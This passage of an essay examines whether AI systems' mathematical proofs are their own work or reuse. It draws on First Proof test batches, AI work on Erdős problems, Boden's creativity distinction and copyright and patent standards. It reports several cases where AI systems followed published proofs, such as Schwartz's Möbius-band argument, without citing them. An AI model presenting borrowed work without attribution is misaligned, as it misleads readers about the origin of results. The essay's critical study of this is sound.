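| Strategy | Pigeonhole principle | The same | Yes |
| Factorisation | A power of 2 times an odd number | A power of 3 times a number that 3 does not divide | Yes |
| Choice of boxes | The odd parts | The parts left after dividing by 3 | No |
| Number of boxes | n | 2n | No |
| Final division | Leaves a power of 2 | Leaves a power of 3 | Yes |

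The translator reused a finished solution. The remaining parts are the choice and number of the boxes. The boxes are chosen the same way, with 3 in place of 2. Their number differs, but it follows immediately because a third of the numbers up to 3n are multiples of 3.

This verdict depends on how much the examiner strikes out. Sorting numbers by their odd parts is a well-known trick that appears in several books. If the examiner strikes it out as common knowledge, only the number of boxes is left to compare, and the translator is cleared. Striking out everything in the public domain, as the court did, would be worse. A mathematical idea belongs to everyone once someone publishes it, so the examiner would have to strike out every published proof, including the finished solutions that the rule is supposed to catch.

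A narrower filter would remove only what a competent solver would bring to any problem of this kind. That again requires a baseline solver, but the levels are still useful because the examiner must name what was taken in order to apply them.

### How First Proof tested AI systems

The best-documented translations by AI systems come from the First Proof tests. For the first batch, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions with encrypted answers, and anyone could try to solve them before the organisers revealed the answers a week later. The experiment had no formal grading. Harvard FAS reports that some submitted solutions were almost impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much of the work mathematicians had done.

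In the organisers' own tests, Gemini and ChatGPT solved two of the ten problems, including one from the mathematician Tamara Kolda. Kolda recounts in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems used a published technique that was not in her own solution, and neither cited it. She suspected a common source only because the two AI solutions were so similar, and she had to find it without help from either system.

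For the stricter second batch, the organisers asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the tests, each contributor wrote down what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it was to find. The organisers screened the problems to exclude any that could be solved with a standard approach or from a closely related proof in the literature, and removed two candidates. They could not screen with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested, because it wasn't available on terms that kept the problems private.

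They then ran four systems themselves. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to work on a problem and check the results. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

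Two or three of the thirty expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. To choose between minor and major revisions, a referee had to consider whether a mathematician in the field could fix the errors so reliably that no one would need to check the correction. The organisers made the final decisions and counted the top two grades as passes.

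| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research*, nine of whose authors worked on the Moonshot Harness, warns against reading this as a score of 70%, because no single system solved all seven. ProofCouncil came closest with six, and the organisers think it would plausibly have solved Problem 6 as well. Momus did worst, but its developers reported that a technical fault had corrupted its run.

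The grades involve some judgement. To get reliable examples of correct and flawed proofs, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out one error-prone system and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of the 39.

### Translated proofs and new ones

Problem 2, from Richard Schwartz, extends his earlier result about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had proved that a strip one unit wide can form a Möbius band without stretching or passing through itself only if it is longer than √3 units, about 1.73. The new problem replaces the smooth paper with flat triangles that change shape. In each triangle, the edge on the strip's border gets shorter and the other two get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit.

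Schwartz's solution has two halves. To prove that the strip must be longer than √3, Schwartz finds two straight lines across it that end up perpendicular in space, in the same plane and without crossing, like the strokes of a T. He then derives the limit by comparing lengths in the T with lengths in the strip. The other half is a construction of bands from strips only slightly longer than √3.

The three systems that passed took the T from Schwartz's earlier paper, and two of them also took its labels. ProofCouncil never cited the paper. The Moonshot Harness cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited Schwartz only as background for the second half, although the first half followed him. One anonymous referee, whose identity the organisers say readers can guess, wrote that it was "pretty shocking" that the Moonshot Harness's bibliography omitted the referee's own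 paper.

All three solutions still passed because Abouzaid and colleagues had told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, an account of how the problems came about, Gilbert had described a stricter standard that required proofs to have correct citations. Even under that standard, adding Schwartz's name would have fixed the attribution without making the argument more original.

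Problem 5 shows how different the result can be when a system assembles known parts itself. The problem concerns a quantity that random noise constantly disturbs and that gets a very sharp push whenever it passes zero. The question is whether this quantity can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. It can't, but the push is so irregular that the classical methods for proving this do not seem to apply.

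The contributors got around this in four to five weeks by using newer methods that require less regularity. ProofCouncil instead used the stochastic sewing lemma, a known tool that builds an estimate from many short time intervals, to show that the push has only a mild effect. It could then apply a classical method after all. The contributors also used estimates from the same lemma, but in a different way and for a different argument. All three referees called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution.

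The solutions to Problem 5 therefore share a component and differ in the integration step. In Problem 6, however, ChatGPT's proof followed the same general plan as the contributors' proof, "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as one referee put it. If sameness were the only test, this would count as reuse. But the contributors had not published their proof, so ChatGPT probably did not copy it. Copyright law requires evidence of copying as well as similarity, so someone who independently writes the same work does not infringe. The reuse rule needs to require evidence of copying too.

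For Problem 1, the solutions from ChatGPT and the Moonshot Harness resembled each other, and both resembled published work by the logician Dan Turetsky, which neither cited. The referees said the omission would be very concerning if the systems had known of that work. They thought it reasonably likely that the systems had, but could not confirm it from the text.

### The third batch

The organisers changed the grading for the third batch, whose results came out on 14 October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A system could therefore do better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one.

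*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a new version of ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven and the academic harness MerLean four, all with web search on. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. First Proof (2026) adds that every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems, and that GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36.

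Attribution improved, but the referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's ten. At least three of Astra's seven correct solutions therefore lacked them. Separate scores can show that a solution is correct but fails to credit its sources, a distinction that the single grade for Problem 2 had blurred. They still don't measure how much of the argument came from those sources, so a fully cited translation and a fully cited new proof could receive the same marks.

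The improvement is also hard to compare with the second batch. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Is translation reuse or own work?

The best argument for calling the solutions to Problem 2 reuse is Schwartz's estimate of its difficulty. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. He had needed about four years, on and off, to prove the original conjecture, which had been open for almost fifty. If he is right, most of the difficulty lay in an idea that the systems took from the published proof. ProofCouncil spent $86 on Problem 2 and $313 on Problem 5, but this is only weak evidence of reuse because costs also depend on how a harness spends its budget.

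One reason to count the passing solutions as original work is that Schwartz had worded the problem so that his published results would not apply directly. A system had to recognise that his article was relevant, understand its proofs and rework them for a different kind of map. Momus skipped the last step. It cited Schwartz's theorem as though it covered the new problem, but the theorem assumes that the paper does not stretch, and the referees rejected the solution. Parts of the passing solutions were also new. In the second half of the problem, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised and impressed the referees.

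Mathematicians also treat some translations as research. Problem 10 asked for a theorem about von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional systems of operators. Its contributors describe their proof as an analogue of an earlier argument about groups, which one of them had published with a colleague. They say that many arguments about groups do not carry over, and that a strong graduate student in the area would need two or three weeks for the problem. If all translation were reuse, the contributors' proof would not count as original work, even though none of the four systems tested produced a passing proof.

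So a translation can be both reuse and original work, and the levels of the copyright test help show how much of each it contains. In Problem 2, the T and the comparison of lengths are reused. The systems themselves recognised the connection and adapted the argument to triangles, and ProofCouncil came up with its six-triangle band. In the divisibility problem, almost everything is reused, because replacing 2 with 3 only required recounting the boxes.

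An examiner who has to give a single verdict should consider what the test was for. First Proof called for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and that a solver could not answer from a nearby proof. The nonstandard insight in Problem 2 was Schwartz's T, and the systems got it from a nearby proof. They deserve credit for a correct solution to a new problem, but the first half of that solution is not evidence that they can find such an insight themselves. Problem 5 is much better evidence, because ProofCouncil got past its main obstacle by a method the contributors had not used.

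## New to the solver and new to the world

People who call a solution original may mean that the solver worked it out themselves, or that nobody had found it before. Purdue University credited 26 people with solving the divisibility problem, which was already in books. All 26 may have worked out their solutions themselves, but none of those solutions was new.

The philosopher Margaret Boden named the two senses in *The Creative Mind* (1990). A valuable idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who comes up with it, even if others have had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody else has ever had it. Boden thought psychology should concentrate on P-creativity. Whether an idea is new in history depends partly on what other people did, which no account of the thinker's mind can explain.

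Own work is close to P-creativity. Both require more than being new to the solver. A proof that an agent has just downloaded is new to the agent, but someone else came up with it.

### Four combinations

In Boden's scheme every H-creative idea is also P-creative, because the first person to have an idea can't have taken it from anyone. Theorems are different. A solver can take the whole idea of a proof from someone else and still end up with a theorem that nobody has stated. So all four combinations are possible:

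| | New to the world | Already on record |
|---|---|---|
| Own work | The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | Aletheia's answer to part of problem 935 |
| Reuse | The divisibility theorem with 101 in place of 2 | Aletheia's answer to problem 333 |

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The conjecture had been famous for decades, so a counterexample published earlier would very likely have been noticed.

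Problem 935 concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. For 9802 = 2 × 13² × 29, the powerful part is 13², or 169. One of Erdős's questions amounts to asking whether the powerful part of n(n+1)(n+2) can exceed n² by as large a factor as one likes. Feng and colleagues give Aletheia's proof that it can:

1. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. For each one, take n = 8y², so that n+1 = x².
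2. Every prime that divides 8y² or x² does so at least twice. So n and n+1 lose nothing, and together they already contribute more than n².
3. For infinitely many primes p, some solution also makes n+2 divisible by p². The powerful part is then more than p² times n².

For example, x = 99 and y = 35 give the numbers 9800, 9801 and 9802, with p = 13.

Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active members of the Erdős website, posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia ran. He posted it on the page for an almost identical problem. Aletheia's log contains no visit to that page, and its base model's training data ended before he posted it, so Aletheia almost certainly didn't get the argument from him. Feng and colleagues rate the argument as graduate-exercise level.

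Reuse can produce new theorems too. The proof about powers of 2 also shows that among any 100n+1 of the numbers from 1 to 101n, one is another multiplied by a power of 101. Perhaps nobody has published this, but only because it isn't worth publishing. In a less mechanical case, Richard Schwartz's Möbius band problem, three AI systems used an idea from a published paper to prove a new theorem.

Problem 333 is an example of plain copying. Aletheia's answer went through the argument of Erdős and Newman's 1977 paper and named the paper in its last line.

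### Which of the two the reuse rule is about

The reuse rule concerns whether a solution is the solver's own work. It limits what a solver may take from others, and a solver can't have taken anything from a proof that never reached it. If novelty were required, all of Purdue's solvers would fail, including any who spent a week on the problem, and someone who replaced 2 with 101 might pass.

Whether a solution is new to the world also depends on when it is found. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) combines a collection of open problems with a set of solved ones for testing whether AI systems can rediscover the answers. It moved four problems from the open collection to the solved set after they were resolved in 2026. An agent that now solves one of the four without seeing the published answer may do exactly what the first solver did, but its solution will be a rediscovery.

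Rediscoveries can be strong evidence of ability. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sébastien Bubeck describes a test based on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The question is how large the steps can be if no step may lower the function's value by more than the step before it. The paper's first version proved that steps up to 1/L always work, where L measures how fast the slope can change, and that some steps above 1.75/L do not. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L work.

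Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of the paper and asked for an improvement. After about 18 minutes the model had a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. The second version already contained a better result, so the model's proof added little to what was known. But the model had not searched the web, its proof was quite different from the one in the second version, and Bubeck estimates that most experts would have needed a few days. An examiner who wants to know what the model can do should care much more about these facts than about who was first.

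In another test, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. Lupsasca had recently worked them out in a paper the model could not access. The model wrongly answered that there were none. Lupsasca then asked about the simpler equation for flat space, which the model solved, and when Lupsasca repeated the original question, the model answered correctly. The symmetries were new to the model, but Lupsasca chose the related problem that led to them and so deserves part of the credit for the integration step.

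Novelty is still useful evidence for an examiner. If no solution exists anywhere, the solver can't have recited one, which is why First Proof used unpublished problems. But a lack of novelty doesn't show that the solver recited the solution, since they may have worked it out independently, and even a new theorem may be a translation of a known one.

### Two standards in law

Copyright law and patent law both protect creative work, but copyright depends on what the author contributed, while a patent depends on what the public already had.

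The leading US case on originality in copyright is Feist v. Rural, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a telephone company, published an alphabetical directory of its customers. Feist, which published directories covering larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying.

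Feist clearly copied Rural's listings, but it won the case. The court held that a work must be created independently, rather than copied, and show at least a little creativity to be protected by copyright. Telephone numbers don't qualify because they are facts, and nobody creates a fact by recording it. Someone who compiles facts can copyright an original selection and arrangement of them, but anyone may take the facts themselves. Rural had listed everyone in its area in alphabetical order, which the court considered too obvious to be creative.

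This standard fits the reuse rule well. The components are like the telephone numbers, which anyone may use, and the integration step is like selecting and arranging them. Putting the components together in the only way anyone would is like listing the numbers alphabetically by name. The court also said that originality does not require novelty. If two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, both poems are original even though neither is novel.

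Patent law would give the second poet nothing. An invention has to be new compared with everything that was public before the application, anywhere in the world. In a 1986 case, In re Hall, a US appeals court held that a single doctoral thesis, catalogued in a university library in Freiburg, could count as a publication for this purpose. Independent invention does not help. The second inventor can't get a patent and may even need the first inventor's permission to use the invention. (Patent law also refuses combinations of known parts that would be obvious to a skilled person.)

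It makes sense for patents to require novelty because a patent restricts everyone, including people who had the same idea independently, so the public should get something new in return. Copyright doesn't need that requirement because it restricts only those who copy. Passing a student takes nothing away from anyone else, so an examiner has no reason to require novelty either. A journal that publishes new theorems does have a reason, and so does anyone offering a prize for the first solution, as Erdős did for many of his problems.

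### Counting AI solutions to Erdős problems

Terence Tao started a community wiki that recorded how AI systems had contributed to the Erdős problems. Three of its categories cover cases in which its editors judged human involvement to be insignificant. *From Solvers to Research* counted the problems in each, using data up to 30 June 2026, after which the wiki stopped adding new data:

| Category | Comparable published work | Problems |
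|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Nobody has identified any | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | People found it afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | People knew of it beforehand | 37 |

"AI standalone" and "AI alongside literature" can describe exactly the same work by an AI system, differing only in what a later literature search found. If no problem is in both categories, searchers had found comparable work for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30%. The true share may be higher, because a search can miss things. "AI building on literature" is more relevant to whether the work is the system's own, since the system may have started from the earlier result. But building on a result is very different from copying it, and the reuse rule allows building on one.

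These counts aren't success rates, because the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried and failed to solve. Its editors chose what to include, its categories overlap, and it mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which tabulates papers reporting AI work on open problems, presents its table as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

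A success rate requires a record of every attempt. Quanta Magazine reports that one Google DeepMind team's best agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. But some problems marked "open" already have published solutions, so even these 9 may include rediscoveries.

In a separate Google DeepMind project, Feng and colleagues also recorded their attempts. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of its 700 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 wrong and 63 correct. However, because of a misprint or an ambiguous definition, 50 of the correct answers addressed a question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, and only the other 13 answered the question he meant.

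Of the five solutions that seemed new in January 2026, three answered only part of a problem. Of the eight problems with published solutions, Aletheia had found the published solution to five and apparently worked out its own for the other three.

Problem 397 is one of those three rediscoveries. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős and the mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal another, with no m used twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many. Its proof uses the fact that C(x) divided by C(x−1) is always 2(2x−1)/x. Here is one case:

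1. C(3) × C(4) divided by C(2) × C(6) is 25/99.
2. C(50) divided by C(49) is 99/25, which cancels that fraction exactly.
3. So C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

The same method works for infinitely many other starting numbers, with the last pair chosen to cancel the fraction the others leave. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same solution. Then someone noticed that the question was essentially one from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as Problem 3 of the first day, and one forum user had complained that it was too easy.

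Feng and colleagues once had nine seemingly new solutions. The number fell to five as they checked the literature and the intended meaning of the problems. On 5 February 2026, after van Doorn pointed out the earlier comment, they reclassified their solution to part of problem 935 as an independent rediscovery. That left four new solutions and nine problems with earlier solutions.

The remaining four may not be new either. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical line, in mirror-image pairs on either side of the crossing. The distances from the crossing are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which prevents four points from lying on a circle. Each point is equally far from both members of any pair on the other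 line, so no point has more than about three quarters of n different distances.

That construction is neat but short. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had already found all the solutions that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of something more general, and never thought them worth publishing. They add that human mathematicians rarely repeat published work. In their view, AI solutions to Erdős problems often do because they are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them.

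### Why a verdict of novelty can always be withdrawn

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a language model had settled an Erdős problem entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price were more successful with problem 728 in January. Tao described that result as missing from the literature "to the best of our knowledge", though people had found similar results with similar proofs.

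Problem 897 concerns additive functions, whose value at a product of two numbers with no common factor is the sum of the values at each, so f(12) = f(4) + f(3). Suppose such a function is larger than the logarithm at some prime powers, by factors that grow without limit. Erdős asked whether its increases from one whole number to the next must also outgrow the logarithm in this way. The AI system Archivara found a construction showing that they need not, and Aristotle checked it in Lean. It then emerged that Wirsing had published an essentially identical solution in 1981. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 897*, an entry in a library of problems written in Lean, now credits the construction to Wirsing and describes Archivara's as a rediscovery.

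The Lean proof is still correct, and what Archivara did hasn't changed. The result could be reclassified because "new to the world" is a claim about everything anyone has ever written, and a single old paper can refute it. Nobody can search all of that writing, so a search that finds nothing can make novelty more likely, especially for a famous problem, but can't rule out an earlier solution.

Whether a result is the solver's own work depends only on what the solver did and what it had seen. An examiner with a complete record of both could settle the question, and finding an older proof later would not change the answer. In practice the record is incomplete, so a judgment that the work is the solver's own can also turn out to be wrong. But an older proof counts against that judgment only if the solver could have had access to the proof, directly or through other sources.

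For problem 935, the examiner can still judge the solution to be the solver's own work, because van Doorn's comment almost certainly never reached Aletheia. The evidence of own work is weaker for problem 897. Wirsing's solution had been in print for more than 40 years, so the close match makes it more likely that Archivara drew on it somehow.

Problem 1089, about the number of distances between points in many dimensions, is more doubtful still. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Gemini found the 1981 remark that settles it, which would make this a case of literature search. But according to Feng and colleagues, their human experts found the remark later. Aletheia's log contains no visit to the 1981 paper, though it mentions the paper's sequel many times. Feng and colleagues therefore list the solution as an independent rediscovery, but they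 think it very likely that the model was repeating something from its training.

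## When joining known parts is more than routine

A solver can combine known parts itself and still achieve very little, because anyone with the same parts might have combined them the same way. Mathematicians have no agreed test for when a combination is routine, but patent law does, because almost every invention combines existing parts. US courts have struck down patents on trivial inventions since at least 1850.

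### What makes a combination obvious

In the United States, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The leading case on combinations, the Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), was about a car's accelerator pedal. Engelgau had patented an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on a pivot that stays in place when the driver adjusts the pedal. All the parts were old. Asano had already patented an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and manufacturers could buy sensors that fitted any pedal. Smith had advised putting such sensors on a part that doesn't move, so that the wires wouldn't wear out. Teleflex, which held the licence for Engelgau's patent, sued its competitor KSR, which argued that the combination was obvious.

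An appeals court rejected KSR's argument. It used the *teaching, suggestion or motivation test*, under which a combination is obvious only if earlier work, the nature of the problem or a skilled person's knowledge gives a reason to make it. Asano's pedal was meant to keep the force on the driver's foot constant, which was not Engelgau's problem, so the court saw no reason for a designer to have started from it.

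The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It kept the idea behind the test, because showing that each part was known doesn't show that joining them was obvious. But it no longer required the reason for joining them to come from work on the same problem. The Court described a skilled designer as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit together inventions that other people made for other purposes. Combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if it produces only predictable results. If a problem has a limited number of identified, predictable solutions, showing that a combination was obvious to try may also show that it was obvious.

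This decision counts against a proposal to fix the reuse rule by judging a recalled item according to the problem its author meant it to solve. The appeals court judged Asano's pedal in much the same way and so overlooked an easy route to the invention.

Two of the older cases the court discussed show what it meant by predictable. In one, an inventor had mounted a heater on a paving machine. Each did only what it would have done separately, so the combination was obvious. In the other, Adams had built a battery that used water instead of acid, with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. His battery was not obvious, because earlier work had discouraged the use of such electrodes (patent lawyers call this *teaching away*) and the parts still worked together unexpectedly well.

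Predictability has to be judged somewhat differently in mathematics, because a theorem does the same thing in every proof that uses it and the conclusion of a valid proof is certain. But a solver may be unable to predict whether the components will fit together. So an examiner should consider whether a skilled solver would have expected, before trying the combination, that it would work.

The European Patent Office's *Chapter VII*, part of its guidelines for examiners, similarly requires an examiner who calls a combination obvious to show that a skilled person would have made it, not just that they could have. Earlier work must have prompted them, at least implicitly, to expect some improvement. An invention that takes several steps is still obvious if the problem leads a skilled person from each step to the next.

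Take the divisibility problem again, with n+1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n. A solver could sort the numbers into boxes in countless ways, but a practised one might be led to the right boxes like this:

1. The problem promises a pair among n+1 numbers, which suggests the pigeonhole principle with n boxes.
2. For this to work, whenever two numbers share a box, one must divide the other.
3. None of the n numbers from n+1 to 2n divides another, so each of them needs a different box.
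4. Every smaller number must join one of these boxes. Doubling it until it exceeds n always leads to exactly one of them, and this puts together the numbers with the same odd part.

The combination is therefore obvious to a practised solver, though not to a beginner.

In Graham v. John Deere (1966), a case about a spring clamp for ploughs, the U.S. Supreme Court told courts to establish what was already known, how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field, which determines how skilled the imagined person is. Courts may also consider indirect signs, such as a long-felt need for the invention and others' failed attempts to produce it. If many skilled people wanted a solution and failed to find one, it probably wasn't obvious.

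Under the law, only the size of the step matters, whether the inventor reached it through long work or a flash of genius. The reuse rule also requires the solver to have taken the step themselves, since a copied proof can contain a brilliant idea.

### Hindsight and neglect

Someone who already knows the answer can easily write down the four steps to the boxes. In Graham, the court warned against reading an invention back into earlier work in this way. The teaching, suggestion or motivation test offers some protection, because it requires a reason that existed before the invention. But people often don't write down combinations that seem obvious to them, so a court that insists on a published suggestion will uphold patents on trivial ones. In KSR, the court accepted more risk of hindsight to avoid this, and asked judges to make their reasoning explicit.

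Mathematicians leave many routine combinations unwritten, so an examiner who called a combination routine only if a published source had suggested it would overrate many proofs. First Proof's second batch had a better safeguard, because contributors recorded what was new in their proofs before the tests.

Other people's failure to solve a problem is evidence of its difficulty only if they tried. Many of Erdős's problems stayed open because few mathematicians worked on them, and AI developers have had much of their success by running models on whole lists of problems. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of its difficulty. An examiner needs to know how many people worked on it and whether they were looking for the kind of answer the solver found.

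### The unit distance conjecture

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is a good test of these ideas because many experts recorded what they thought of it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the proof by OpenAI's model, and each adds a personal comment.

Erdős wanted to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that a distance that occurs often becomes 1. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², for example, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Larger numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs. The number of pairs grows like n to a power slightly above 1, but the power falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement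 could keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount.

The new construction does exactly that:

1. Points in a grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Replace these with numbers from a larger system, called a number field. The degree of a field measures its size, and the field behind Erdős's grid has degree 2.
2. Find many numbers in the field that have length 1. In suitable fields, certain ordinary primes split into many pairs of factors. Choose one factor from each pair, multiply them, and sort the possible products into a limited number of classes. By the pigeonhole principle many products share a class, and comparing these gives numbers of length 1.
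3. Picture the field as a grid in a space of many dimensions. Take the grid points in a bounded region and project them onto a plane. The numbers from step 2 become steps of length 1 between these points.
4. Let the degree grow while keeping the primes fixed. With f equal to half the degree, there are at most Aᶠ points, and twice the number of pairs is at least Bᶠ, where B is larger than A. The power therefore never falls below log B / log A, which is greater than 1.

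Most of the components were already known. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had combined split primes with the pigeonhole principle in a similar way. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields in which the quantities that could spoil step 4 stay under control, and other mathematicians had used such towers to construct codes and pack spheres. The new ingredient was to let the degree grow. As Arul Shankar explains in the *Remarks*, Erdős had used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the model varied the number system and kept the same primes.

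The evidence gave a skilled mathematician no reason to try a sequence of fields. Will Sawin notes that the most natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points from it. With this approach, every choice of field gives the same result as Erdős's grid. This suggested that the choice of field didn't matter, which comes close to what patent law calls teaching away.

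Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts behind the *Remarks* would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's proof. But without that proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group. The experts could have found the combination but would not have looked for it, so it was not obvious by the European standard.

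The "would" standard, however, mixes up difficulty and motivation. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer either way. But Thomas Bloom suspects most of them tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it was true. The discoverer had to spend serious time trying to disprove it, believe other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (the source of the towers) to construct a counterexample. Eighty years of failure show that few people met all these conditions, but they are weaker evidence that a counterexample was hard to find for someone who did.

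Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, based on the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is the number of possible series that experts without hints could try, which is 8 for three bits but more than a million for twenty.

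For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. That takes only one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. It had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, and even a short hint can be very hard to find if everyone expects it to be wrong. A further hint, from Sawin, is to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the whole series of hints would be fairly short, much shorter than the one needed for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances, a related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended the AI's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

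Both approaches depend on whom one imagines solving the problem. Wood and Shankar, who knew the relevant number theory, had never heard of the problem. Gowers had thought about it but lacked the background to assess the number theory in detail. The combination was far from obvious to a geometer working alone, but a team of geometers and number theorists told to look for a counterexample could probably have found it.

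A more sceptical essay, vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, argues that the model was probably lucky. On this view, it joined known techniques without being able to tell whether the result was true, and outsiders don't know how many failed attempts went unpublished. This objection wouldn't matter in patent law, but it matters when measuring the model's ability, because one success in ten attempts suggests far more ability than one in ten thousand. The model's reasoning is evidence against pure luck. Alon and colleagues quote its remark that the enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Shankar, it tried many ideas quickly, but worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

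### Creative and elementary

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each one, so checking its arguments no longer required mathematicians.

One result concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that at least one is not. The Rényi Institute in Budapest, where one of the mathematicians behind the earlier work is employed, outlines the argument:

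1. If a group is sofic, finite networks can approximate it. Gábor Kun had proved that for groups with a certain rigidity, called Kazhdan's property (T), these networks break up after a negligible change into well-connected pieces.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown that a good enough approximation on a single well-connected piece severely restricts any other group whose operations commute with those of the first.
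3. Astra found a way to match the separate pieces with one another and extract a single well-connected approximation, so that Kun and Thom's theorem applies.
4. A carefully chosen copy of a group called Thompson's group V violates the restriction, so the group that contains it can't be sofic.

HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that the institute belongs to, says the proof "relies crucially" on the earlier results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces Astra's key step to papers from 2016 and 2019, and attributes the model's success to patience in assembling puzzle pieces. But Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

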